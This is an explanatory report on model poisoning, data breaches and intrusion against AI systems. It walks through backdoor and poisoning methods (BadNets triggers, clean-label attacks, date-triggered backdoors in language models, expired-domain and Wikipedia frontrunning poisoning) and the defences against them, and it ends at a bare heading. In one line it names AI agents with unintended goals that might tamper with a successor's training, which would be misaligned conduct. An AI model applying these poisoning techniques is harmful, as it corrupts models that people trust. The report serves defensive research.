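# Model poisoning, data breaches and hacking as threats to AI systems

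## What AI security protects, and against whom

AI security is the protection of an AI system's data, model and infrastructure against deliberate attack. It overlaps with ordinary computer security, since AI runs on ordinary computers, but it also has problems that come from how AI systems are built. Developers train these systems rather than writing out rules for them. Training adjusts the weights, a very long list of numbers that determine what the system does, until the system does well on many examples. Attackers can corrupt the examples or the weights (model poisoning), copy the weights, the datasets or the users' records (a data breach), or break into the organisation that holds them (an intrusion, which is what most people mean by hacking).

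*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) breaks any security problem into an asset, an adversary and a vulnerability. The asset is whatever has value: the weights, the training data, the computers, or the job the system performs. The adversary is a person or group that intends harm, and the vulnerability is a weakness the adversary can use. A security problem requires all three. For example, a mislabelled photograph in a training set is a weakness, but it is a quality-control problem until somebody intends to exploit it.

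The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that researchers, policymakers and practitioners use the term "AI security" inconsistently. The report counts accountability as part of AI security, though most definitions leave it out.

### From collected text to a running assistant

A language model learns to predict which piece of text comes next by training on other people's writing, so protecting its behaviour includes protecting that text before the model exists. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) to make the best use of the available computing power. No staff can read that much, so developers copy text from the web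 in bulk and filter it by machine. An attacker can therefore get text into the training data without any access to the company. For instance, some dataset publishers distribute only a list of web addresses, and an attacker can buy a few of the domains and change what they serve.

In pretraining, the next stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and the training procedure adjusts the weights after each attempt. This produces a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant. Text planted by an attacker would affect the model at this stage. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) calls poisoning of pretraining data by outsiders a "spray and pray" operation, because the attacker cannot control whether the text survives the filters, enters the final selection or has the intended effect. Someone with access to the training code can corrupt the model more directly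 by changing the algorithm or a software library it depends on.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Vassilev and colleagues use InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant model, as their example. People wrote ideal answers, and the developers fine-tuned the model on them. People then compared alternative answers, and the developers used those comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the developers used reinforcement learning to adjust the assistant's weights, making it more likely to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

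Post-training datasets are small compared with the web and mostly private, so poisoning them usually takes an insider, as Banerjee and Aarne point out. But an insider can read the filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne also think companies probably vet post-training data less strictly than web data, though they offer no measurement. If a developer trains on users' ratings, a group of outside users can also poison the data by coaxing bad answers out of the assistant and giving them a thumbs-up.

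During and after training, developers save the weights to files called checkpoints. A thief can copy a checkpoint, and a saboteur can replace it. Banerjee and Aarne worry about a replacement they call a model swap, in which the adversary trains a poisoned version elsewhere and substitutes it for the real one. They worry much less about someone zeroing weights or adding random noise, because developers log the model's error at every checkpoint and would notice a sudden jump. These logs are less reassuring against a small, targeted edit that leaves the average error unchanged.

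Checkpoint files also pose an older danger, malicious code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes how an attacker can hide such code in a model file or its metadata, so that loading the model runs the code on the user's machine.

At deployment, the developer either publishes the weights for anyone to download or keeps them on its own servers and answers queries over the internet. If the weights are published, anyone can fine-tune the model to remove its refusals or upload an altered copy for others to use. An outsider can only send queries to a hosted model, unless someone breaches the servers. Other companies then build products on the model and connect it to documents, mailboxes and tools, and each connection is another place where hostile text can enter or private data can leak.

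### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers classify harms by the property the victim loses. Confidentiality means that secrets stay secret, and an AI system's secrets include its weights, its training data, users' inputs and the model's answers. Integrity means that nobody alters anything without permission. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) divides it into the integrity of the input data, the model and the output, since an attacker can corrupt what reaches the user without altering the model. Availability means that the system keeps working for the people entitled to use it.

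The title threats fall on this grid as follows.

| | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model poisoning** | Sometimes: a planted behaviour can leak data | The usual loss: the model does what the attacker chose | Sometimes: enough bad data makes the model useless |
| **Data breach** | The usual loss: someone copies records, datasets or weights | Untouched by copying alone | Untouched by copying alone |
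| **Intrusion** | At risk if the intruder can read files | At risk if the intruder can change data, code or checkpoints | At risk if the intruder can delete files or halt machines |

The row for intrusions looks different because an intrusion is a means of access, and the harm depends on what the intruder does next. Poisoning and data breaches can happen without one, since a poisoner can publish web pages and an employee with a valid password can take a dataset. One loss can also lead to another. Once attackers have a copy of the weights, they can study the model at leisure and design stronger attacks on the version still in service.

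Banerjee and Aarne argue that companies protect availability unprompted because outages cost revenue, give confidentiality a fair amount of attention, and give integrity too little. They are making the case for spending on integrity, so their claim calls for some caution. But the imbalance is easy to believe, because customers notice an outage within minutes, whereas a backdoor (a planted behaviour that appears only when a certain trigger is present) can go unnoticed until someone supplies the trigger.

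### The NIST classes of attack

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. They distinguish predictive AI, which assigns labels or numbers (e.g. a spam filter), from generative AI, which produces text, images or other media.

Attacks on AI systems are divided mainly by the stage at which they occur, and those during training are called poisoning attacks. The first known one dates from 2006 and targeted a system that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. Two years later, researchers poisoned a spam filter by training it on spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. The filter learned to treat those words as signs of spam and started blocking real messages. Vassilev and colleagues class this attack as availability poisoning because it degrades the system's overall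 performance. Targeted poisoning changes the output for only a few chosen cases. Backdoor poisoning ties the bad output to a trigger and is harder to carry out, because the attacker has to plant the trigger in the training data and later get it into the input.

Attacks on a finished model are at least as varied, and much of the field works on them:

- In evasion, the attacker alters an input, such as the surface of a stop sign, so that a trained model misreads it as something else.
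- In prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into text that a language model will process, which works because the model receives its orders and its reading matter through the same channel.
- In model extraction, the attacker queries a hosted model many times and works out from the answers details of its weights or design, or builds a substitute that performs about as well.

Queries can also breach confidentiality by exposing training data, even if nobody has broken into the system. In membership inference, the attacker tests whether a particular record was in the training set. Learning that alone can harm a patient if the set consists of people with a rare disease.

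The taxonomy groups attackers' goals according to the grid above, but replaces confidentiality with "privacy compromise". Researchers in adversarial machine learning commonly use "privacy" to cover stolen model details as well as exposed personal data. For generative AI, the taxonomy adds misuse enablement, which covers attempts to get around the restrictions a developer has placed on a model. These include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Jailbreaks fit the older grid poorly because the service stays up and no secret has to leak for the attacker to get output that the owner meant to withhold.

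Some attackers control the weights, the source code or some of the training data, while others can only send queries. Attackers' knowledge of the system ranges from everything, in white-box attacks, to almost nothing, in black-box attacks. White-box assumptions are often unrealistic, and researchers use them mainly to test defences against the worst case. For hosted models, they become realistic when an attacker steals the weights.

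Vassilev and colleagues deliberately exclude from their taxonomy attacks on the platforms that host AI, which they assign to conventional cybersecurity, and flaws that cause failures without an attacker, such as inaccuracy. AI security has to cover both an intruder who copies a model's weights off a server and a customer who reconstructs the same weights by querying the model many times. Because of the first exclusion, the taxonomy has a class only for the customer's attack.

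### Two uses of "model poisoning"

In the NIST taxonomy, poisoning attacks include data poisoning, where the adversary controls part of the training data, and model poisoning, where the adversary controls the model and its parameters. Much of the research on model poisoning concerns federated learning, in which many participants train on their own data and send only weight updates to a central server, which combines them. A compromised participant can send a harmful update. The other common setting is the supply chain, where an attacker offers a ready-made model containing a backdoor for others to build on.

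Microsoft uses the term "model poisoning" more broadly, to mean that an attacker embeds a hidden behaviour in a model's weights during training. This includes a backdoor introduced through planted documents, because the definition depends on what the model ends up containing. Microsoft distinguishes model poisoning from malware, the hidden code that runs when someone loads a file. Vassilev and colleagues, however, include malicious code from a supplier under model poisoning.

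From here on, this report uses "model poisoning" broadly, to mean the deliberate corruption of what a model has learned. Data poisoning does this through training examples. Weight tampering does it by altering the weights, or the updates that form them, and corresponds roughly to NIST's narrower use of "model poisoning". Malware in a model file is not model poisoning in this sense, because it is a means of intrusion and does not change what the model has learned.

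### Who the attackers are

For attacks on integrity, Banerjee and Aarne rank states first. States have the money, the patience and a record of sabotaging industrial and nuclear equipment, though the diplomatic consequences of being caught restrain them. Insiders come next, including recruits of a foreign intelligence service, people with a grievance, and executives who can override the controls meant to catch them. Terrorist groups might try, with cruder methods and less chance of success. Banerjee and Aarne also list AI agents that have acquired goals their developers did not intend and that might tamper with a successor's training.

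Ordinary criminals are missing from the list because, according to Banerjee and Aarne, corrupting a model pays badly compared with stealing one or using ransomware. They describe a possible exception, in which someone buys shares and then biases a model that investment funds consult in favour of those shares, but they judge the scheme too uncertain and laborious to attract many criminals.

This seems right for the most advanced models, but it does not hold for machine learning in general, as some of the cases that Vassilev and colleagues collect show. Around 2016, spammers sent millions of messages to try to poison Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious mail would get through. Someone submitted many near-copies of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a service that analyses suspicious files, and this led to the family's misclassification. In 2016, vandals on Twitter poisoned Tay, a Microsoft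 chatbot, in less than 24 hours, and Microsoft withdrew it. All of these systems kept learning from data that strangers sent them, which made poisoning easy enough for people with modest motives.

### Attack and accident

An AI system can also do harm without an attacker. A chatbot may give wrong medical advice because its training data was thin, and a user may act on it. Lin and colleagues class such failures of reliable behaviour as AI safety problems, and use intent as their working distinction between safety and security. People disagree about where the line falls in hard cases, but an example from communications engineering shows why they draw it.

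Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. To catch errors, she adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message by a public formula. Bob applies the formula to the message he receives and compares the result with her checksum. Suppose the message is 4 1 7 and the formula is "add the digits and keep the last digit of the sum". Alice sends 4 1 7 with the checksum 2. If noise turns the 1 into a 6, Bob computes 7, sees that it doesn't match, and asks her to send the message again. Real checksums use better formulas but work the same way.

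An adversary, Eve, who can alter messages on the line can defeat this check. She changes the message to 9 1 7, computes the new checksum, 7, and sends both, so Bob's check passes. A more complex public formula would not help, because Eve can compute it too. A message authentication code does help. It is a number computed from the message and a secret key that only Alice and Bob share, so Eve cannot produce a valid code for her altered message without the key. Noise can change a message in the same way Eve does, but the checksum that is enough against noise fails against her because she knows about it and adapts.

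A plain checksum stored beside a checkpoint will reveal a disk error, but an intruder who swaps the checkpoint can swap the checksum too. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend that developers sign their checkpoints, which requires a secret key, and verify provenance (the record of where a file came from and who changed it) at every stage of development.

A signature shows only that a file is the one the developer saved. If poisoned text entered the training data months earlier, the developer will unknowingly sign a poisoned model, and the signature will be valid. Checking what a model has learned is much harder, and mathematics helps less with it. Cryptographers can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues report that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. They add that developers adopt most defences because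 these appear to work in practice, which leaves the defences open to new attacks.

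## The BadNets experiment and how poisoned data plants a hidden rule

A spam filter can illustrate how planted examples change a model. Suppose the filter gives each message one score, such as its number of sales phrases. The developer has ten legitimate messages with an average score of 2, and some spam with an average score of 8. A simple training rule puts the boundary halfway between the averages, at 5, and the filter blocks every message that scores higher.

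An attacker then gets five messages into the training set, each with a score of 11 and the label "legitimate". The fifteen "legitimate" scores now add up to 10 × 2 + 5 × 11 = 75, so their average is 5. The boundary moves to 6.5, halfway between 5 and 8, and spam that scores 6 gets through. Nobody has changed the filter's code, and the training rule has worked as designed.

The attacker does more damage by choosing the scores carefully. Five ordinary spam messages mislabelled by accident would probably score about 8, which would move the boundary only to 6. A single planted message scoring 35 would do as much damage as the five at 11, although a developer who checks for odd values would spot it sooner.

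### The attacker's optimisation problem

Write D for the clean training data, P for the poison and w for the model's weights. The attacker's problem is then:

> choose P to maximise A(ŵ), where ŵ is the w that minimises L(D ∪ P, w)

L is the training loss, which measures how badly a model with weights w fits the clean and poisoned data together. A measures what the attacker wants, such as the amount of spam that gets through. The attacker picks the poison that serves them best, given that the victim will train as well as possible on the whole dataset. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of poisoning research, call this bilevel programming, because one optimisation sits inside another. The spam filter is also an example, because computing its two averages minimises a loss. An average is the number with the smallest total squared distance from the examples.

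The problem is hard to solve because every change to P changes ŵ, so in principle the attacker has to retrain the model to evaluate each candidate. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) gave an early demonstration of poisoning on a type of classifier that allows a shortcut. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. This boundary usually shifts smoothly when one training example moves a little, so the attacker can calculate which way to move the example.

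Biggio and colleagues trained classifiers on 100 images to tell two handwritten digits apart, such as 7 and 1. They started the attack with an image of one digit labeled as the other. Their program found the small pixel change that would most increase the classifier's loss on a separate set of images, made that change, updated the classifier, and repeated these steps until the loss stopped rising. In their reported examples, adding one such image to the training data raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Flipping the label without changing the pixels did significantly less harm.

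The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew all the other training images and whose one planted image made up about 1% of the set. Results also varied considerably between runs. Biggio and colleagues point out that the attacker had to control the planted image's label, which a spammer can't do if the filter's users label the mail. An owner who tested the damaged classifier on fresh digits would also notice that something was wrong.

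Deep neural networks have no such shortcut. *MetaPoison* (2020) describes the exact two-level problem as intractable for them and offers an approximation. An attacker can also skip the optimisation and follow a fixed procedure, as in the BadNets experiment.

### How BadNets worked

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) considers a customer who pays another company to train a neural network. The customer specifies the network's design, supplies the data, and accepts the model only if it does well on test images the trainer has never seen. A dishonest trainer who could change the design might add a second network that detects a trigger and overrides the first network's answer. Because the customer has fixed the design, the trainer has to get the same effect by changing only the weights.

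The trainer copies a random selection of training images, adds the trigger to the copies, gives them the label the attacker wants, and trains the network on the originals and copies together. If a copy shows a stop sign with a sticker and is labeled "speed limit", the shape and lettering indicate "stop" and only the sticker predicts the label, so the network can reduce its loss by learning to respond to the sticker. On all the other images, the usual features still work best. A neural network has enough weights to learn this hidden rule and keep the ordinary one, whereas the one-score spam filter could not learn such an exception because moving its boundary affected every message nearby.

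Gu and colleagues first tried this on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The trigger was either a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner or a small pattern of bright pixels there. They checked that this corner was always dark in the original images, so no clean image could set off the backdoor. They then trained networks to classify one digit as another whenever the single pixel was present, and tested all 90 combinations of digits. Errors on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the backdoor failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. They also trained a network to classify every triggered digit as the next one up.

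The attack worked when altered images made up 10% of the training data, a large share compared with later attacks. In some runs, Gu and colleagues also had to adjust training settings such as the step size, which a dishonest trainer can do but an outsider who only supplies data cannot.

The traffic-sign tests used 8,612 images of American signs, classed as stop, speed limit or warning signs. The trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note that showed a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. Gu and colleagues added it to the training images digitally. The table gives the main results. For attacks meant to produce a particular wrong answer, the last column shows the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered tests in which the planted behaviour appears.

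| Test | Honest network, clean images | Backdoored network, clean images | Backdoored network, triggered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, each read as the next one up | 99.5% correct | 99.5% correct | 99.4% attack success |
| Stop sign read as speed limit, yellow square | 90.0% correct | 89.3% correct | 90.3% attack success |
| Stop sign read as speed limit, bomb | 90.0% correct | 87.1% correct | 94.2% attack success |
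| Stop sign read as speed limit, flower | 90.0% correct | 90.2% correct | 93.7% attack success |
| Swedish signs, after retraining | 72.7% correct | 74.9% correct | 61.6% correct |

Gu and colleagues describe all three stop-sign networks as comparable to the unpoisoned network in accuracy on clean images. That is fair for the networks with the yellow square and flower triggers, but the one with the bomb trigger was only 76.3% accurate on speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the unpoisoned network. A customer who checked each class separately might have rejected it.

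In another version, the sticker made the network give a random wrong answer for any sign. This network got 1.3% of signs with stickers right, while a network trained on clean data got 82.0% of them right, so the stickers did little harm by themselves.

Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that the trigger can be a physical object, though one photograph is weak evidence that the attack would work from a moving car or in bad weather.

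### What survived retraining

Many developers download a trained network and retrain only its last layers for a new task, a practice called transfer learning. Gu and colleagues simulated this by adapting the poisoned American network to Swedish signs, which the dataset divides into five classes. They kept the early layers, which pick out shapes and colours, and used only clean Swedish images to retrain the final layers, which turn those features into an answer.

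On clean signs, the resulting network was 74.9% accurate, slightly better than the 72.7% accuracy of one adapted from an unpoisoned network. When the sticker was present, its accuracy dropped to 61.6%, while the other network's dropped only to 70.2%. The neurons that detected the sticker were in the layers that the user had kept, and they still fired. Gu and colleagues showed that the sticker still reduced accuracy after the retraining, but not that an attacker could still dictate a particular wrong answer.

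They could increase that loss by multiplying the weights leading into the sticker-detecting neurons by 20 before releasing the American network. Accuracy on triggered Swedish signs then fell to 45.1%, about 25 points below the honestly trained network's accuracy. The paper's abstract reports this 25-point drop. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%, so a stronger backdoor was easier to notice.

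Users of the Caffe Model Zoo, the most popular source of trained networks in 2017, could have downloaded a poisoned network without noticing. The Zoo listed 39 models, and Gu and colleagues found 22 linked pages that gave no checksum for the model file. On another page, the checksum did not match the file, and none of the 24 comments mentioned it. Gu and colleagues suspected that the owner had forgotten to update the checksum, but a malicious replacement would have looked the same to users. They recommended that repositories require digital signatures.

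### Why ordinary accuracy tests missed the backdoor

Developers normally test a classifier on data held back from training, which estimates its accuracy on similar inputs. None of the held-back digits had a bright pixel in the corner, so the test did not activate the backdoor. A larger test set from the same source would have measured accuracy on clean digits more precisely, but it would not have revealed the trigger either.

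Trying possible triggers one by one soon becomes impractical. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels, a black-and-white patch of 3 by 3 pixels can have 512 patterns in 676 positions, which makes about 346,000 candidates. Other sizes, shades and shapes would add more. A plain accuracy test does not look for triggers, but researchers have since built backdoor scanners that search for them more selectively.

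Inspecting the training data can work better than testing the model, if the defender has the data. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) trained a classifier on 1,024 images they knew to be clean, then used it to look for suspicious labels among 50,000 images, 100 of which were poisoned as in BadNets. Of the roughly 300 images whose labels fitted worst, about 20 were poisoned, and a person could see at a glance that their labels were wrong. Finding even a few would warn the developer. In the BadNets scenario, though, the dishonest trainer adds the poison after receiving the customer's data, so the customer never sees the poisoned images.

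### The types of data poisoning

Cinà and colleagues divide data poisoning into much the same three types as the NIST taxonomy, according to which inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong. The type of poisoning also determines what the attacker must do once the model is in use and whether a normal test is likely to expose the attack.

| Type | Inputs that go wrong | Must the attacker alter the input later? | Does an ordinary accuracy test reveal it? |
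|---|---|---|---|
| Degrading the whole model | Any input | No | Yes, if the damage is large |
| Attack on one chosen input | The chosen input | No | Very unlikely |
| Backdoor | Any input with the trigger | Yes, to add the trigger | No, unless the test contains the trigger |

Turner and colleagues note that attacks meant to degrade a model's overall performance tend to work only on simpler models, because a large network can memorise bad examples and still do well on clean ones. The same capacity lets a network hold a backdoor without losing accuracy.

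An attacker who wants to change the result for one input may be unable to put a trigger on it. For example, a retailer might want a spam filter to block a competitor's emails but cannot edit them. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) introduces an attack for this situation. It is also a clean-label attack, meaning every poisoned example looks correctly labelled to a person.

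Suppose the attacker wants a classifier to mistake a certain photograph of a fish for a dog. They start with a photograph of a dog and adjust its pixels to minimise

> ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here x is the poison image, t is the fish photograph, b is the original dog photograph, and f(x) is the list of features that the network computes from x just before it produces an answer. The first term makes the poison image's features similar to those of the fish. The second term, weighted by β, keeps the image looking like the dog, so a person will correctly label it "dog". Retraining moves the network's decision boundary to put the poison image on the dog side. Since the fish has nearly the same features, it usually ends up on that side too.

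Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a network that had already learned general image features, retraining only its last layer to separate dogs from fish. They ran 1,099 trials, each with a different target and one poison image, and every trial succeeded. Overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. They caution that this success rate is unusual. The last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights but was trained on only 1,801 examples, so it could fit every example, including the poison.

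The attack was much weaker when training could change every layer of the network. The early layers then learned to give the poison image the features of its own class, so the target's classification did not change. With about 50 poison images, Shafahi and colleagues achieved success rates of up to 60%. The attacker in these experiments did not know the training data but knew the network and its weights, which is plausible when a developer starts from a public model.

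Attackers can also plant backdoors using clean labels, but adding a trigger to correctly labelled images is not enough. If the attacker puts a sticker on pictures of birds labelled "bird", the network can recognise the birds without the sticker, so it is unlikely to learn the trigger. Turner and colleagues found that even when they poisoned 25% of the images this way, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one class. They then distorted the birds slightly, so that a person could still recognise them but a network would find it difficult. This made the trigger the easiest clue to the label, and the network learned the backdoor. They also repeated the trigger in all four corners, because developers often crop and flip images during training and might otherwise cut it out.

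Clean-label backdoors leave the labels correct, so checking for wrong labels doesn't reveal them. These attacks soon required less data and less knowledge. The attack in *Narcissus* (2022) altered 0.05% of the training set, and the attacker needed only some typical examples of the class that the trigger was meant to produce.

### From image classifiers to language models

Most of this early work concerned image classifiers far smaller than today's AI assistants. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) examined 65 papers and found that the same types of attack also apply to text, with some changes.

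The closest equivalent of the sticker in text is a meaningless string. In early attacks, the attacker inserted "cf" into training sentences and changed their labels. Readers easily notice such strings, so researchers moved on to triggers that leave the text looking normal, such as a certain writing style, a choice of synonyms or an unusual sentence structure. A date can also serve as a trigger, with the model behaving well until a particular year appears in its input. These triggers get around ONION, a common defence that deletes words whose removal makes a sentence more fluent, because they add no odd word to delete.

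The planted behaviour can also be more varied in a language model, which can produce an insult, insecure code or a slanted summary, than in a classifier, which can only choose the wrong label. Fendley and colleagues therefore define attack success as a score between 0 and 1, which can reflect how insulting or slanted the output is. They also describe attacks in which the trigger is a subject that users bring up anyway. One group of researchers poisoned fine-tuning data so that the model associated James Bond or Joe Biden with positive sentiment. As in Shafahi and colleagues' attack, the attacker does not need to alter later inputs, but the effect extends to a whole topic instead of a single image.

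Clean labels are harder to achieve in text because adding a single word, such as "no", can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while changing a few pixels rarely changes what a picture shows. Attackers usually rewrite whole sentences or substitute synonyms. They also need to poison more of the data when the labels must be correct. In one comparison that Fendley and colleagues report, a method reached 90% attack success by poisoning 0.145% of the data with wrong labels, but needed 1.5% with correct ones. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes a way to hide text poison even from someone who knows the trigger, by using training sentences that contain none of the trigger's words.

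Developers often fine-tune a downloaded language model on their own clean data, much as the sign detector was retrained on Swedish signs. Fendley and colleagues found that this sometimes removes a backdoor. It completely removed one that responded to headlines about events after the model's training, but many others survived, including some that made models write vulnerable code. Some attackers also design their poison to withstand further training. Developers therefore cannot assume that fine-tuning a model from an untrusted source has removed its backdoors.

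Nearly all the attacks in the review add or replace text. Fendley and colleagues point out that an attacker could also delete examples, but that researchers have barely studied this. Developers already remove large amounts of unwanted text when they prepare a dataset, so malicious deletions could be hard to tell from routine filtering.

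## Poisoning datasets gathered from the web

Most poisoning experiments start with the attacker's examples already in the training set. An outsider who wants to corrupt a model trained on web data first has to get the examples in, usually without knowing which pages the developer will collect. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) introduces two cheap ways to do this, one for datasets that consist of links to images and the other for Wikipedia.

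### Buying expired domains

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses. LAION-5B, for example, contains the addresses of five billion images, each with a caption. The images would fill several hundred terabytes, which discourages maintainers from distributing copies, as do copyright and privacy concerns. Anyone who trains on such a dataset downloads the images from the original sites, perhaps years after the maintainers compiled the list.

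By the time someone downloads the dataset, some of the sites have gone. Domain names are leased, and if the owner stops paying, anyone can buy the name and serve new content from the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different content at the same address. The attacker can't add addresses or change captions, but doesn't need to know when people will download the dataset, since every download after the purchase will include the new images.

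In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets and checked which of the expired ones were for sale. They found that $60 a year would buy control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. The table shows what $1,000 would buy in eight of the datasets, and whether the maintainers publish hashes, a defence explained below.

| Dataset and release year | Images | Images on expired domains | Images within reach for $1,000 | Hashes of the image files |
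|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig, 2010 | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | Yes |
| FaceScrub, 2014 | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | Yes |
| VGG Face, 2015 | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | No |
| CC3M, 2018 | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | Added after the warning |
| Conceptual 12M, 2021 | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | Added after the warning |
| LAION-400M, 2021 | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | Added after the warning |
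| COYO-700M, 2022 | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | Only a weaker kind |
| LAION-2B-en, 2022 | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | Added after the warning |

Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but a new dataset can be vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought the domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000.

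The attack only matters if people still download these datasets. To check whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of an image. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests. Even by this strict count, an attacker could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

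The researchers then tested the effect on a copy of LAION-400M, using a model that learns to match images with captions. Since the attacker can't write captions, they looked on cheap domains for images whose captions contained a chosen word, such as "apple". They replaced 1,000 of these images with copies of one unrelated picture, so that the model would learn to call that picture an apple. This worked for six of the ten pictures they tried, although each set of copies made up only about 0.00025% of the dataset. In a second test, they replaced images whose captions were marked as unsafe with harmless pictures, and nine out of ten of these pictures then set off the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator.

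Carlini and colleagues also searched for signs that somebody had already done this, such as a domain that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one such domain in CC3M, but it belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. They found no malicious case in LAION-400M, though they could inspect only a sample of the domains whose images had changed.

### Timing an edit to Wikipedia

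Anyone can put false text into Wikipedia, but editors usually remove vandalism within minutes. The live site forbids crawlers, so model developers train on snapshots of it. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, makes snapshots of the English edition on the 1st and 20th of each month. A bad edit included in a snapshot stays there even after editors remove it from the site. An attacker who knows when the snapshot program will reach an article can make the edit just beforehand. Carlini and colleagues call this frontrunning.

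The program takes nearly a day to copy the English Wikipedia. Several processes run at once, each copying its own block of articles in order of their ID numbers. Wikimedia publishes the starting time, and the pace changes little from one snapshot to the next. The attacker can therefore predict the time tᵢ at which a process will copy article i:

> tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

Here t₀ is the time at which the snapshot starts, and "prev" marks times from the previous snapshot. If a process copied an article six hours into the last snapshot, it will probably copy that article about six hours into the next one. Wikipedia doesn't publish the time at which each article was copied, but the edit history gives a good estimate. The copying time falls between the last edit included in the old snapshot and the first edit that missed it, and the articles before and after it in the queue narrow that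 range further. Most predictions were within about half an hour of the copying time that Carlini and colleagues later reconstructed.

They then used 18 months of edit records to measure how long bad edits last. A malicious edit fails if it comes after the copying time or if an editor reverts it before then, so the share that succeeds is:

> the average, over all articles, of (1 if the edit comes in time, otherwise 0) × (the chance that it survives until the snapshot)

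To be cautious, Carlini and colleagues used the earliest plausible copying time for the first factor and the latest for the second. With the best choice of timing, the result was 6.5% of articles. They made no edits, and they acknowledge that Wikipedia's rate limits and bans would probably prevent an attack on that scale. The 6.5% is therefore more useful as a low estimate of the chance that one well-timed edit will succeed than as an estimate of how much of Wikipedia somebody could corrupt.

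Of the 35 other language editions of Wikipedia examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. The estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so the timing is easier to predict. Datasets for languages other than English also often rely more heavily on Wikipedia.

### Hashes and delayed snapshots

Maintainers can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image along with its address. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and an attacker cannot feasibly make a different file with the same hash. The user's software computes the hash of each downloaded image and discards any image whose hash doesn't match the published one. This check needs no secret key, because someone who buys an expired domain can't change the maintainer's list of hashes.

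Checking images against cryptographic hashes discards usable data, because the hash also changes when a website harmlessly resizes or recompresses a picture. Of the 3.3 million images in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals, so strict checking would have discarded the other 1.8 million. A perceptual hash tolerates small changes and would keep more of them, but attackers can make a poisoned image with the same perceptual hash as the original. COYO-700M provides only perceptual hashes.

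After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six of the ten datasets added cryptographic hashes: CC3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The researchers also added an option to check hashes to img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the requests to their domains. The option is off by default. PyPI's *img2dataset* page suggests it to users who want to be "extra safe" and warns that it will also discard some good images.

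PubFig and FaceScrub had hashes before the warning, but Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could check them. Three large web datasets released after the warning had no hashes. When peer reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard protection is missing, Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset released in the last decade lacked it. They also said that LAION-400M's maintainers had made the hashes optional because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

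One proposed defense for Wikipedia is to copy the articles in random order. Bad edits last about 2.5 hours on average, so an attacker who doesn't know when in a 24-hour period an article will be copied has roughly a 10% chance of success. This is higher than the 6.5% estimated for the present system, but that estimate is deliberately low. About 32% of reversions take more than an hour, and an attacker can usually time an edit to within an hour, so the real success rate today could be closer to a third.

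Wikimedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Editors revert about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would cut the number of bad edits in the snapshot by about four fifths. The data would be a day older, and Wikimedia would have to decide which moderators to trust. Neither change would help much with articles that few people watch or edits that look correct to a human reader. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the vulnerability, but Carlini and colleagues do not report any change to the snapshots.

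### Comments on ordinary web pages

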